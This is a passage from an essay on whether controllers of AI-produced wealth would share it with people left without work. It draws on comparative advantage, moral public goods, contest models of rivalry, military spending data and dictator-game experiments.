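Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that superintelligent advisers would make a controller think harder about its values. Politicians choose advisers who already share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong, and a controller can use an AI the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that most people would not follow the advice of a version of themselves that had reflected for millions of years, because its views would seem alien to them. MacAskill says, however, that a surprising number of people he has talked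 to believe that even a world under one ruler would have a good chance of turning out nearly as well as possible.

### What trade can and cannot do

If goodwill is scarce, people could perhaps trade for what they need. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them produces everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky answers that the law compares trading with not trading, rather than with taking the other side's land. Horses lost their jobs once cars were cheap, and many were slaughtered because their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted one and couldn't get it for less elsewhere. People whose labour has lost its value, and who own little else, have almost nothing to offer a controller.

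Trade could still help excluded people indirectly if a group held power and some of its members cared about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe deals between people who value different things. For example, most powerful people might want an ordinary happy society near home, while a few want to fill the universe with as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Similarly, a few members who cared strongly about the excluded could offer indifferent colleagues something in return for letting those people have the Earth.

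Such bargains work best when the parties want different places or have different attitudes to time and risk. They also work when one use of resources can satisfy two sets of values. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care only about wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent AI might help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody could break.

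Linear wants make these bargains harder. If each side has a very specific idea of how best to use every galaxy, any compromise wastes most of the resources by both sides' standards. Two sects that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Even if two linear parties found a shared project that satisfied both almost perfectly, each would get only about twice what it could have got alone.

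This is less of a problem for the would-be recipients, since most of their wants are easily filled. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that satisfying such wants could take a very small share of cosmic resources, and they think people should aim to do it. But someone with power has to ask for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists would be ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred were a serious altruist, then so would be about one in ten of the people with linear wants, who are the ones competing for galaxies. A thousand people sharing power would very probably include some of these altruists, but a single controller might easily not be one. Moorhouse and MacAskill count concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good outcome through trade.

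Threats can make bargaining harm the people it was meant to help. In one of their examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he thinks worthless. If he agrees, he loses the resources, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. A colleague can exploit a powerful person's concern for an excluded population in the same way, and that population might have been safer if nobody powerful had cared about it.

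Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, because suffering may take few resources to produce or may count for more than happiness. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who make them. A legal system could forbid extortion, but they are not sure that everyone would agree to such a system or that it would last.

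### Causes that many people value a little

Forethought's essay on moral public goods describes how groups can be generous even when their members are quite selfish. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A moral public good is something many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Milton Friedman wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but unwilling without that assurance.

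Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each owner can fill his galaxy with simulated copies of himself, which only he values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. He values a galaxy of his own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, and doubling the amount of either doubles its value to him. Without an agreement, every owner makes copies. If they all agree to build civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies of civilisations in place of one galaxy of copies, which is a thousand times better by his own standards.

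A second example adds ordinary personal needs, which can be fully satisfied, and assumes people are far more selfish. Total wealth is $100 trillion, and each person values his own copies five billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who decides | Spent on personal needs | Spent on copies | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
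| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

When people act together, each dollar that one person commits brings ten billion dollars to the shared good, which is enough to overcome even that degree of selfishness. In general, when both wants are linear, a coordinated group of *n* equally rich people will pay for the shared good if each of them values it at more than 1/*n* of his private uses. Each member of a group of a thousand who can bind one another therefore needs to value it only a thousandth as much as a lone controller, who has to value it more than his own projects.

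Binding the members to contribute is difficult, because each would most like the others to pay while he carries on making copies. Governments solve this today by taxing everyone. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work just as well, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. Someone might even alter his own mind to stop valuing the shared good so that he doesn't have to pay for it. The essay therefore favours spreading power widely, under a government able to collect taxes for causes people have voted for.

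Spreading power does not increase giving to good causes under every kind of preference. If personal wants can be fully satisfied, a dictator has only one person's wants to meet instead of ten billion people's. A satiated dictator can therefore give more than many people who fail to coordinate, and for some preferences more than people who succeed. If people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on good causes, as the logarithmic controller does, neither coordination nor the distribution of power changes the total. Forethought thinks much of today's giving follows this pattern, since people who learn that a charity is far more effective than they had believed rarely give a larger share of their income.

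Forethought also suggests a more speculative reason for a lone dictator to be generous. If the universe is vast enough, it may contain enormous numbers of other decision-makers who reason as he does. His choice to fund something widely valued would be evidence that they are choosing likewise, although he cannot influence them. This idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. It implies that he effectively belongs to a huge group even if he rules the Earth alone. To act on this reasoning, he would have to accept a disputed theory of how to make decisions and believe that his choices resemble those of distant strangers.

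None of these mechanisms determines who benefits from the generosity. A group may agree to punish wrongdoers too harshly, or to keep large parts of space as nature reserves. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values his nation's benefit a hundred times more than the good of everyone. If he has a billion fellow nationalists in a world of ten billion, joining them gets him ten times as much of what he values as joining the whole world would. The other nine billion people would get nothing from that agreement.

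## Rivalry that turns surplus into power

Extra comfort eventually stops being worth much to a rich controller, but extra strength stays valuable while a rival is also getting stronger. If two hostile states both become a thousand times richer, each can afford a thousand times as many weapons, and neither is any safer. A controller in that position may never feel that it has money to spare. In that case, premise 4 of the abundance argument, that nothing else makes sharing costly, fails because *K* includes any effect a gift has on the controller's chances against its rival.

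### Half the prize, at any scale

The standard model of such struggles comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who studied how people compete for official favours. Each contender spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize, and the losers don't get their money back. In the simplest version, described in Corchón's *The theory of contests*, a contender's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A contender that spends $2 billion against a rival's $1 billion has a two-in-three chance of winning.

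Suppose the prize is worth *V* to each of two rivals, who spend *G*₁ and *G*₂. On average the first one gains

*V* × *G*₁/(*G*₁ + *G*₂) − *G*₁

It keeps spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

*V* × *G*₂/(*G*₁ + *G*₂)² = 1

Because the rivals are alike, they spend the same amount, *G*, and the condition becomes *V*/(4*G*) = 1, so each spends *V*/4. Together they use up half the prize, and each has a 50% chance of winning it, the same as if neither had spent anything.

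Two equal rivals together spend half the prize however large it is, so they would spend $500 billion competing for $1 trillion and $500 trillion competing for $1,000 trillion. Adding rivals increases the waste, because *n* equal rivals together spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, which is 90% for ten rivals.

A larger prize may also attract more contenders. In Corchón's model, people choose between entering the contest and doing productive work. In the simplest case, the number who enter is the square root of the ratio of the prize to what each could earn by working. A prize 10,000 times larger would attract 100 times as many contenders if earnings stayed the same, and even more if earnings fell. But few people could afford to compete for control of advanced AI, so the model applies better to lobbying over its profits.

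Some contests also create wealth. Companies racing to build better AI may produce useful technology, and outsiders may benefit from cheaper services. But a company trying to win still has a reason to spend its profits on more research before giving any away.

### What a gift does to the odds

Now suppose that two rivals have equal budgets and put everything into the contest, except that one of them first gives away a share *s*. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to

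(1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*)

The chance of winning does not depend on the size of the budget, so making both rivals a thousand times richer does not change it. A rival that gives away 1% of its budget while the other gives away nothing has a 49.75% chance of winning, and one that gives away 10% has a 47.4% chance.

A slight lead may matter much more than this formula implies. For a more decisive contest, the formula raises each side's strength to a higher power, *m*, before comparing the two. If *m* is 10, a side that is 10% stronger than its rival wins about 72% of the time.

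| Share given away | Giver's chance if *m* = 1 | If *m* = 10 | If *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.97% | 49.75% | 47.5% |
| 1% | 49.75% | 47.5% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 47.4% | 25.9% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

For small gifts, the loss is close to *m* × *s*/4. A controller therefore loses little by giving away a share that is very small compared with 1/*m*, but it could lose everything by giving away a much larger one.

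That makes the difference between a floor and a fixed percentage more important. With enough growth, a floor has almost no effect on the odds. But even after a millionfold increase in wealth, a basic income fixed at 11% of GDP, the level in Nayebi's model, would leave the giver with a 47.1% chance of winning in the mildest contest and 23.8% if *m* were 10.

Repeating the gift adds to the cost, because the giver could have reinvested the money. Suppose both rivals' wealth grows by 30% a year. If one gives away 1% of its wealth every year, it will have half as much wealth as the other after 69 years. If it instead pays for a fixed floor that takes 1% of its wealth in the first year, the floor takes less than 0.8% in the second year and a smaller share each year after that, so the giver never falls more than about 4.3% behind.

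A controller may still give even if its contest with rivals never ends. Suppose it values victory at 1 and puts a weight of 0.01 on the logarithm of its gift, as in the earlier model of goodwill. It then gives about 4% of its wealth if *m* is 1 and about 0.4% if *m* is 10. These shares stay the same however rich it becomes, so the recipients get richer as it does.

All of these results assume that relative strength decides the contest. Corchón also describes models in which the absolute difference in spending decides it, and in those models growth can make generosity more dangerous. For example, suppose a contender that spends $1 trillion less than its rival has a 27% chance of winning. On a common version of the formula, a controller that gives away 1% of a $1 trillion budget still has a 49.75% chance against an equally rich rival. If both budgets grow to $1,000 trillion, 1% is $10 trillion,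 and the giver's chance drops to about one in 22,000. A fixed floor would reduce its chance by the same amount at either level of wealth. Corchón considers such models problematic because the odds depend on whether one counts in dollars or cents, which is a good reason to treat relative strength as the normal case.

### Guns and butter

Real states don't put everything into fighting. They divide their resources between military power and the things they want for their own sake, a choice that economists call guns or butter. (The political scientist Robert Powell used the phrase in the title of a 1993 article, *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*.)

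A small extension of the contest model includes this choice. Two states each divide resources *R* between guns and butter. They then fight over all the butter, and each state's expected share depends on its guns. Each state does best by putting a fraction *m*/(*m* + 1) of its resources into guns, which is 50% if *m* is 1, 91% if *m* is 10 and 9% if *m* is 0.1. Again the fraction doesn't depend on *R*, so growth alone gives neither state a reason to disarm.

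But even a state that keeps spending half its output on weapons has a thousand times as much left for civilian use after a thousandfold boom. Its ruler could feed strangers by giving up some luxuries and no weapons. Rivalry prevents sharing only if the ruler would rather spend that money on more weapons or on itself.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, found that rivals can keep living like this without any authority above them only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Otherwise the arrangement may break down, for example into a hierarchy. Highly decisive contests, in which giving is most dangerous, are therefore the least likely to last.

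### What richer states spend on arms

States today spend far less on weapons than these models would suggest if a modest military advantage let one state take another's wealth. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) estimates world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5% of world output. In the guns-and-butter model, states would spend that share only if doubling one side's forces raised its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.4%. Nuclear weapons and alliances help explain why states gain so little from conquest.

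Several countries became rich while spending little on defence. Japan spent 1.4% of its output on defence in 2025, its highest share since 1958, and it became one of the world's richest countries in the years between. Germany's share rose above 2% in 2025 for the first time since 1990. China increased its military spending by 62% between 2016 and 2025, but its economy grew just as fast, so the share was 1.7% in both years. Eleven of the 40 biggest spenders, including India, Türkiye and Vietnam, spent more in real terms in 2025 than in 2016 but a smaller share of their output.

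Military spending also fell when a major rival disappeared. Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of global defense spending* (2026) includes a chart of SIPRI's figures since 1988, which shows a clear drop in inflation-adjusted world spending after the Soviet Union collapsed. This is good evidence that a controller without serious enemies would not keep buying weapons out of habit.

The same data are less reassuring about controllers who do have enemies. World military spending has risen for eleven years in a row, and its share of GDP, which was 2.2% in 2016, is now the highest since 2009, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). The share has risen since 2016 in 27 of the 40 biggest spenders. Poland's went from 1.9% to 4.5%, and Ukraine's went from 3.7% to 40% as it fights for its survival.

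When a threat grows, military needs can take priority over other uses of money. According to SIPRI, Russia has steadily cut the civilian "social policy" part of its budget since 2022 while spending more each year on a military-related part. Germany has exempted military spending above 1% of GDP from its limit on government borrowing. In wartime Bengal, military priorities hindered famine relief.

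World military spending is about eleven times Giving What We Can's estimate of the yearly cost of ending extreme poverty. But governments spend an average of only 6.9% of their budgets on the military, so they can't claim that it leaves no money to help others.

Military budgets may be a poor measure of rivalry between AI powers. Unlike a missile, which does little for a country's economy, a data centre can design medicines as well as weapons. If general AI capacity decides which state wins, a state could spend nearly all its surplus on that capacity while its official defence spending stayed at 2% of output.

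### When a state no longer needs its people

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of the paper *Gradual disempowerment*, thinks competition between states will make them treat their own citizens worse. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argued that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies. If machines do the work and the fighting, a state gains nothing from treating people well, and one that continues to do so may fall behind a less scrupulous rival.

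Duvenaud's main concern is unrest. He imagines that 30% or 40% of the population have no work and plenty of time to demand a larger share of what AI produces. Roadblocks that a state can tolerate when most people have jobs would then bring it down, so any party in power would have to restrict protest. Wiblin pointed out the tension that people would lose their political power because they had become too good at using it. Duvenaud agreed, and added that governments today have to let people move around freely so that they can get to work, a reason that would no longer apply.

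This argument is stronger about liberty than about income. A state could ban demonstrations and still give everyone a comfortable home, and might even find that doing so was the cheapest way to prevent demonstrations. Duvenaud concedes that keeping people alive may be "very cheap" and that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they would not keep some small income forever. He thinks people might live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy grew around them.

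He foresees danger later, when the economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again and people would have to compete with machines for it. In his example, ten or a hundred people live on an acre that could support simulations of millions of minds, and the government starts to regard the acre's residents as "criminally decadent".

At ten people to the acre, eight billion people would need about 2% of the Earth's land. A state that set aside 2% of its resources for them, against an equal rival that set aside nothing, would have a 49.5% chance of winning if *m* were 1 and a 45% chance if *m* were 10. At a hundred people to the acre, the chance would be 49.5% even in the more decisive contest. A state with some goodwill could accept losses this small. But growth would not reduce them, because people need about the same fraction of the Earth however productive the rest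 of it becomes.

Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that nearly everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100, mainly because he expects competition to win in the end. He calls himself an amateur in history and economics and wants specialists to improve on his analysis.

### Satisfaction and fear

Rich rivals might lose interest in fighting. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that prosperity gives a conqueror more to take but also makes each additional dollar less valuable to someone who already has plenty. Garfinkel concludes from the evidence that people become satisfied quickly enough for conflict to lose its appeal. Assadi cautions that this depends on present-day human psychology, which could change.

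Satisfaction reduces greed much more than it reduces fear. In the earlier model, the controller whose wants are satisfied fastest values a fortune of *W* at −1/*W*. With 10 units of wealth, it gains 0.05 in value if it seizes another 10 from an equal rival, and loses 0.9 if it is defeated and left with one unit. With 1,000 units, it gains only 0.0005 if it seizes another 1,000, and loses 0.999 if it is left with one.

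The poorer of these two controllers would start a war only if it had about a 95% chance of winning, and the richer one only if it had a 99.95% chance. If both sides knew this about each other, they could safely disarm and give the savings away. But suppose the richer controller believes that its rival will attack next year with an even chance of success. It then does better to attack now even if it has a 45% chance of losing. It has almost nothing to gain from the war and fights anyway, to avoid being ruined. (A controller that wants rank for its own sake has another reason to fight.)

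A controller satisfied with what it has also risks losing to one that wants more. In the basic contest, each rival's chance of winning is proportional to how much it values the prize. If one values victory a tenth as much as the other, it spends a tenth as much and wins about 9% of the time. The controller most willing to share its wealth may be the one least willing to fight for it, unless it understands that it must win in order to share anything.

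Whether fear would keep rich factions competing depends on what happens to the losers. A satisfied controller can accept defeat if its faction would keep its homes and safety, but not if it expects prison or death, however wealthy it is.

### How the rivalry could end

A controller that has defeated its last rival can give without weakening itself. If no controller ever becomes that secure, Assadi worries about an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer or the subject of a farming society, though nobody had planned it.

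The equivalent in space would be a race in which colonists who used resources for anything except making more colonists gradually fell behind those who didn't. Even a tiny annual gift could eventually put the giver at a disadvantage, as in the compounding example.

Assadi thinks that preventing this would require at least one of three conditions: a world government that forbids destructive competition, separate powers that coordinate well enough to do the same, or defence so much easier than attack that each power can ignore its neighbours. Someone who gives each condition an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more if nothing else could prevent it.

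Uneven growth could produce a world government by conquest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi notes that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% today to perhaps 95%. Even then, the country might not be secure, because a coalition with the remaining 5% could have nuclear weapons. A world government would also increase the risk of worldwide tyranny, since people would have no free country left to compare it with or copy.

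Strong defences would let groups share with little risk to their safety, without putting one ruler over everybody. Assadi mentions the isolated peoples of the Andaman Islands, who could keep hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships able to reach them. In the contest model, better defences lower *m*, so a controller can give away more before its safety suffers. Some writers suggest that generous groups could compete as hard as everyone else at first and pursue their own values once distance protected them. The expansion of the universe may eventually provide that protection for groups of galaxies, but only after tens of billions of years, which is too late to help people alive today.

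Rivals could also agree to share at the same time. If each gives away 10%, both are weaker by the same proportion and the odds stay at 50%. But each side has to make sure that the other does it, which is difficult. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked innocent but secretly cheated. The winning program could pass off an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling a fake.

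One remedy is for each side to deposit money that it forfeits if it breaks the agreement, as some researchers have proposed for environmental treaties. The deposit would have to be large, because a controller that secretly kept its 10% while its rival gave would raise its chance of winning to 52.6% in the mildest contest, and to 74% if *m* were 10.

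## Experiments on giving when it costs little

In a dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how much of an experimenter's money to pass to a stranger. The stranger can't refuse the division or retaliate, and normally never meets the dictator. A controller who has no rivals and needs no one's consent faces much the same choice. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it, so a gift looks like direct evidence for premise 3 of the abundance argument, that the controller has at least slight goodwill.

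In an early version of the dictator game from 1986, three-quarters of students chose to split $20 evenly with another student rather than keep $18. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) points out that this choice was hypothetical. People keep more when the money is real. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of the experiments done up to that time. According to *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019), the average gift was 28.3% of the money, and dictators gave nothing 36% of the time.

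The recipient gets more in the ultimatum game, where he can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Offers in that game average 40–50% in industrialised societies. The recipient in the dictator game, who can't refuse, therefore seems to get roughly a third less, but most dictators still give something.

If one person had sole control, the 36% of dictators who gave nothing would matter more than the average gift of 28.3%. If a thousand people shared control and behaved like these dictators, the generous ones would give enough for everybody, but with a single controller there would be about a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. This is a very rough guide, because in the standard game each dollar given costs the dictator a full dollar. Someone who refuses to give on those terms may still have some goodwill, and the abundance argument depends on very little.

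### Larger stakes

Larney and colleagues looked for experiments that varied the amount of real money to be divided. They found 31 usable comparisons, 18 of them from dictator games, with 3,233 participants in total. Dictators gave a slightly smaller share when there was more money. The difference was 0.14 standard deviations, which would be about four percentage points if gifts had a standard deviation of 25 points. In the ultimatum game, the amount of money made almost no difference, perhaps because people feared rejection more when they had more to lose.

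In the typical dictator-game comparison, the larger sum was 4.5 times the smaller one. In the earlier model, a controller with linear preferences gives a fixed amount however rich it is, so it would have cut the share it gave away from 28% to about 6%. Participants in the dictator role behaved much more like the logarithmic controller, who gives away a constant share.

Giving seems to fall further as the gap between the stakes widens. Larney and colleagues fitted a line to the dictator games, and on that line every tenfold increase in stakes lowers giving by about another quarter of a standard deviation. A hundredfold increase would lower gifts by 0.44 standard deviations, and a millionfold increase by 1.4, enough to reduce the average gift to zero. But no dictator game in the analysis compared sums that differed by more than a factor of 100, so the millionfold prediction is little more than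 a guess. A much smaller share could also still be a much larger gift. For example, 28% of $10 is $2.80, while 0.001% of $10 million is $100.

The comparison with the widest range of stakes used Bangladeshi money, with stakes rising from about one day's wages to about a hundred days' wages. Gifts fell by 1.1 standard deviations, the largest effect in the analysis. In another version of the experiment, where dictators took money instead of giving it, higher stakes made no clear difference. Each version had only 45 participants, so neither result is very reliable.

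These studies are weaker evidence about abundance than they may seem. A student dividing $20 is hardly richer than one dividing $5, and a labourer given a hundred days' wages to divide probably has urgent uses for all of it. Raising the stakes gives subjects more to lose, whereas the abundance argument is about a controller who already has so much that losing a little hardly matters. To test that argument, an experimenter would have to make people rich and then ask them to share, which would cost more than any research budget allows.

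### Cheaper gifts

Researchers can also make giving cheap by multiplying whatever the dictator passes on. Andreoni and Miller did this with 176 economics students in *Giving According to GARP* (2002). (GARP is a test of whether a person's choices are consistent with one another.) Each student made several decisions about how to divide tokens with a stranger, and a token was sometimes worth more to the student and sometimes more to the stranger. In one decision, the student divided 40 tokens worth 10 cents each if kept and 30 cents each if passed on, so giving the stranger a dollar cost the student only 33 cents. The experimenter later paid out on one decision picked at random.

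Across all eight to eleven decisions, 23% of the students kept everything, whatever the terms. Another 14% always gave the stranger exactly as much money as they kept, and 6% gave each token to whoever would get more for it, which made the total as large as possible. Andreoni and Miller sorted the other 57% by which of these patterns they came closest to. Altogether, 47% were selfish or nearly so, 30% favoured equal amounts, and 22% favoured the largest total.

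They also fitted a formula to the choices of each of the less consistent groups. The table shows how much of their budget each kind of student would give up according to those formulas. The last row shows how much the students actually gave up on average.

| Kind of dictator | Proportion of students | If a $1 gift costs $3 | If it costs $1 | If it costs 33 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always selfish | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
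| Mostly selfish | 24% | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| Always equalising | 14% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Mostly equalising | 16% | 45% | 38% | 32% |
| Always efficiency-minded | 6% | 0% | Varies | 100% |
| Mostly efficiency-minded | 16% | 4% | 28% | 78% |
| Average of all students' choices | 100% | 20% | 23% | 32% |

The equalisers gave up less of their own money as giving became cheaper. With 40 tokens to divide on even terms, a strict equaliser passes 20 to the stranger, and each person gets $2. If passed tokens are worth three times as much, he passes only 10, and each person gets $3.

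The efficiency-minded students responded most strongly to the price, giving almost nothing when gifts were expensive and most of their tokens when gifts were cheap. But the mostly selfish students provide the best support for the abundance argument. They would give up only about 5% of their budget when a dollar for a stranger cost them a dollar, but gave up nearly a quarter when it cost 33 cents. If the same formula held at a price of one cent, they would give up about 99%. That price is far outside the range Andreoni and Miller tested, but the trend fits the argument that people who look almost completely selfish can become generous once giving is cheap enough.

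The students who always kept everything are harder to interpret. Under the abundance argument's formula, a person gives when their goodwill weight is greater than the price of giving, provided sharing has no other drawbacks. So someone who refuses at 33 cents has a goodwill weight of less than about a third. That weight could be 0.1, one in a million, or zero. With enough wealth, the argument would work for the first two but never for zero. Andreoni and Miller warned that someone they had classed as perfectly selfish might give if the price were lower.

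Only a final group of 34 students got the experiment's cheapest terms, which let them give $1 at a cost of 25 cents. Those students gave up 37% of their tokens on average. In a separate part of the session, eight of the 34 reduced their own earnings to reduce a stranger's, so some people may count others' gains as a loss.

### When dictators can also take

Standard dictator games let people give money or keep it, but a real controller could also take what others already have. List found that this option changes behaviour a great deal.

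List gave pairs of University of Maryland students $5 each, then gave one student in each pair, the "dictator", another $5 to keep or share. When dictators could only give, 71% gave something, and the average gift was $1.33. A second group of dictators could also take $1 from the other student, and only 35% of them gave anything. A third group could take up to $5. Only 10% of that group gave anything, and the group took $2.48 on average.

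If the first group had given because they wanted the strangers to have more money, an extra option they didn't want should have made no difference. List suggests they were partly trying not to look selfish. A person in authority had just handed them money and asked if they would like to share it, and giving nothing was the meanest thing they could do. Once they could take money, they could avoid the meanest choice just by leaving the other person's $5 alone. Still, some of List's dictators who could take the whole $5 took less or nothing.

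List's results come from only 24 dictators in the basic game and between 46 and 50 in each of the others, but later work supports the main finding. Engel had found that the option to take made no significant difference. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined his data in 2014 and found that this option clearly reduced giving, although most of his other results held up.

Flage (2024), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments and 7,262 decisions and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict List's, that dictators are more generous when they take from the recipient than when they give. In those games, the experimenter describes the money as the recipient's and the dictator decides how much of it to take. List instead kept the option to give and added an option to take money the recipient already had. The two findings are compatible if people dislike taking what belongs to somebody else but feel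 less obliged to give once they have refrained from taking.

The last of List's experiments fits that explanation. He had both groups sort mail for a charity for half an hour, for which the dictators earned $10 and the others $5. The dictators could then give or take up to $5. Two-thirds did neither, while only 6% gave anything and only 28% took anything. The average amount taken fell to $1.

A person who controls AI-produced wealth will probably believe he earned it. If he behaves like List's workers, he will mostly leave other people's property alone and give them nothing from his own. People who own houses or shares when he takes control could tolerate that, but it would not help people who have only their labour to sell. Flage's result suggests that recipients would do better if the controller thought of some of the wealth as theirs from the start. A public fund that gave every citizen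 a share before the boom might lead him to think this way, in addition to any legal protection it offered.

### Choosing not to know

Some people avoid an obligation to be generous by not finding out what would help. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber) tested this by letting dictators remain uncertain about the consequences of their choices. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes the experiment in detail.

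The dictator chose between $6 and $5 for himself. In one version of the game, the other person got $1 if the dictator took $6 and $5 if he took $5. The dictator could therefore give $4 by giving up $1, so each dollar given cost him 25 cents, the same as the cheapest gift in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. In the other version, the recipient's payments were swapped, so taking $6 was better for both. Dictators could click a button to find out for free which version they were playing, but 44% chose without clicking.

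Dictators who knew from the start that a sacrifice would help the other person behaved much more generously. Many people will apparently pay a dollar to avoid knowingly hurting someone but would rather not find out that they face that choice. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result with a procedure that hid each dictator's choices even from the experimenters.

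The finding has held up well since then. Grossman and Hua collected 14 published studies using this game, in which 1,492 of 3,332 people, or 45%, avoided the information. The rate ranged from 16% to 73%, depending on the circumstances. Fewer people stay ignorant if the screen shows the information by default or if they have to choose whether to see it, and more do under time pressure. Some of those who stay ignorant may not be paying attention, and a few seem to avoid learning what generosity will cost them because they have decided to be generous regardless. Experiments with Norwegian subjects, with donations and with people who had some reason to trust each other have found no effect.

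When being fair costs them less, people are less likely to avoid learning how their choices affect others. This is one of the better-established patterns, and it favours the abundance argument, because a controller who could give everyone a good life for a trivial sum would have little reason to avoid that information.

A controller could look away much more easily than the students in these experiments, however. The students had only to click a button, and they knew there was another person in the next room or at another computer. The controller would never meet most of his eight billion potential recipients, and he could choose which reports reached him. He might also be able to have an AI system manage the economy and never ask it what happened to people who owned nothing. Grossman and Hua's evidence on defaults suggests that a routine report on how the poorest were living could do some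 good if he read it.

### Rich and elite dictators

Most of these subjects were students, who had fewer resources than a controller would have and probably different habits. Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) ran similar games with Dutch millionaires. The millionaires gave more than subjects in earlier experiments had, and they gave more to people with low incomes when those people could not reject the offer than when they could. This is encouraging for defenders of the abundance argument, because it suggests that complete power over the division did not make these rich people less generous.

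The sums were tiny compared with a millionaire's savings, though, so giving them away required almost no sacrifice. That matches premise 2, that the controller will hardly miss what it gives. Such small gifts don't show whether the same people would give 1% of their fortunes every year if asked. A controller who had to fund a floor in the early years of an AI boom would be giving up much more than that.

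Rich people may also give money more readily because they have plenty of it. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* describes experiments in which Tutic and his colleagues had people divide $15 in one game and time on a menial task in another. People of higher status gave more money but less time. The researchers thought that dividing money with a poorer person reminds people of a social norm that the rich should help the poor, while dividing a chore does not. If so, a rich controller's generosity would depend partly on whether that norm survived, and the norm comes from a society in which other people can still praise or shame the rich.

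Fisman and colleagues (2015) studied students at Yale Law School, many of whom go on to hold positions of power. Compared with a broad sample of Americans, the law students gave less weight to the other person and cared more about efficiency than equality. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, efficiency-minded people gave the most when giving was cheap. An efficiency-minded controller might therefore be very generous in an age of abundance, unless he decided, like the happiness-maximiser described earlier, that creating new people was a more efficient use of his resources than helping existing ones.

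These studies cover people who became rich or entered an elite school in ordinary ways, not people who had beaten rivals in a contest for control.

### Privacy and lasting power

Dictators may give more because the experimenter can usually see or work out what they did. Researchers have tried to remove this influence with double-blind procedures, in which nobody running the experiment can link a decision to a person. Andreoni and Miller cite two such studies, in which the average gifts were 9.2% and 15%, compared with 23% for their own subjects on even terms. The studies also differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of the generosity seen in the laboratory depends on being observed.

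If a rich controller were sure to give even 9%, that would be far more than was needed. Privacy would do the most harm if it led people who would have given a little to give nothing. List asks why students who send cash to anonymous strangers in experiments so rarely do so elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, nobody has just handed them the money and asked whether they would share it.

A controller would have to keep giving for decades, whereas a subject in a dictator game usually decides only once. Some evidence on repeated giving comes from public goods games, in which each player divides tokens between a private account and a shared one that pays everybody. Andreoni and Miller used their subjects' choices to predict giving in several such experiments. The predictions were roughly right for the first round and for the average over all rounds, but players gave less than predicted in the last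 round. They may have learned over time that others were giving little, or they may have stopped giving because they had no future cooperation to gain. A controller who needed nobody's cooperation would be in a similar position to players in the last round.

The game tests premise 3 but assumes premise 4, that sharing has no other drawbacks, because a dictator has no rivals to fear. The dictator's position also lasts only a few minutes and is worth a few dollars, so subjects have no time to get used to it. Experiments that give subjects power over others come closer to a controller's situation in this respect, but that power also ends with the session.

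## Experiments and surveys on relative standing

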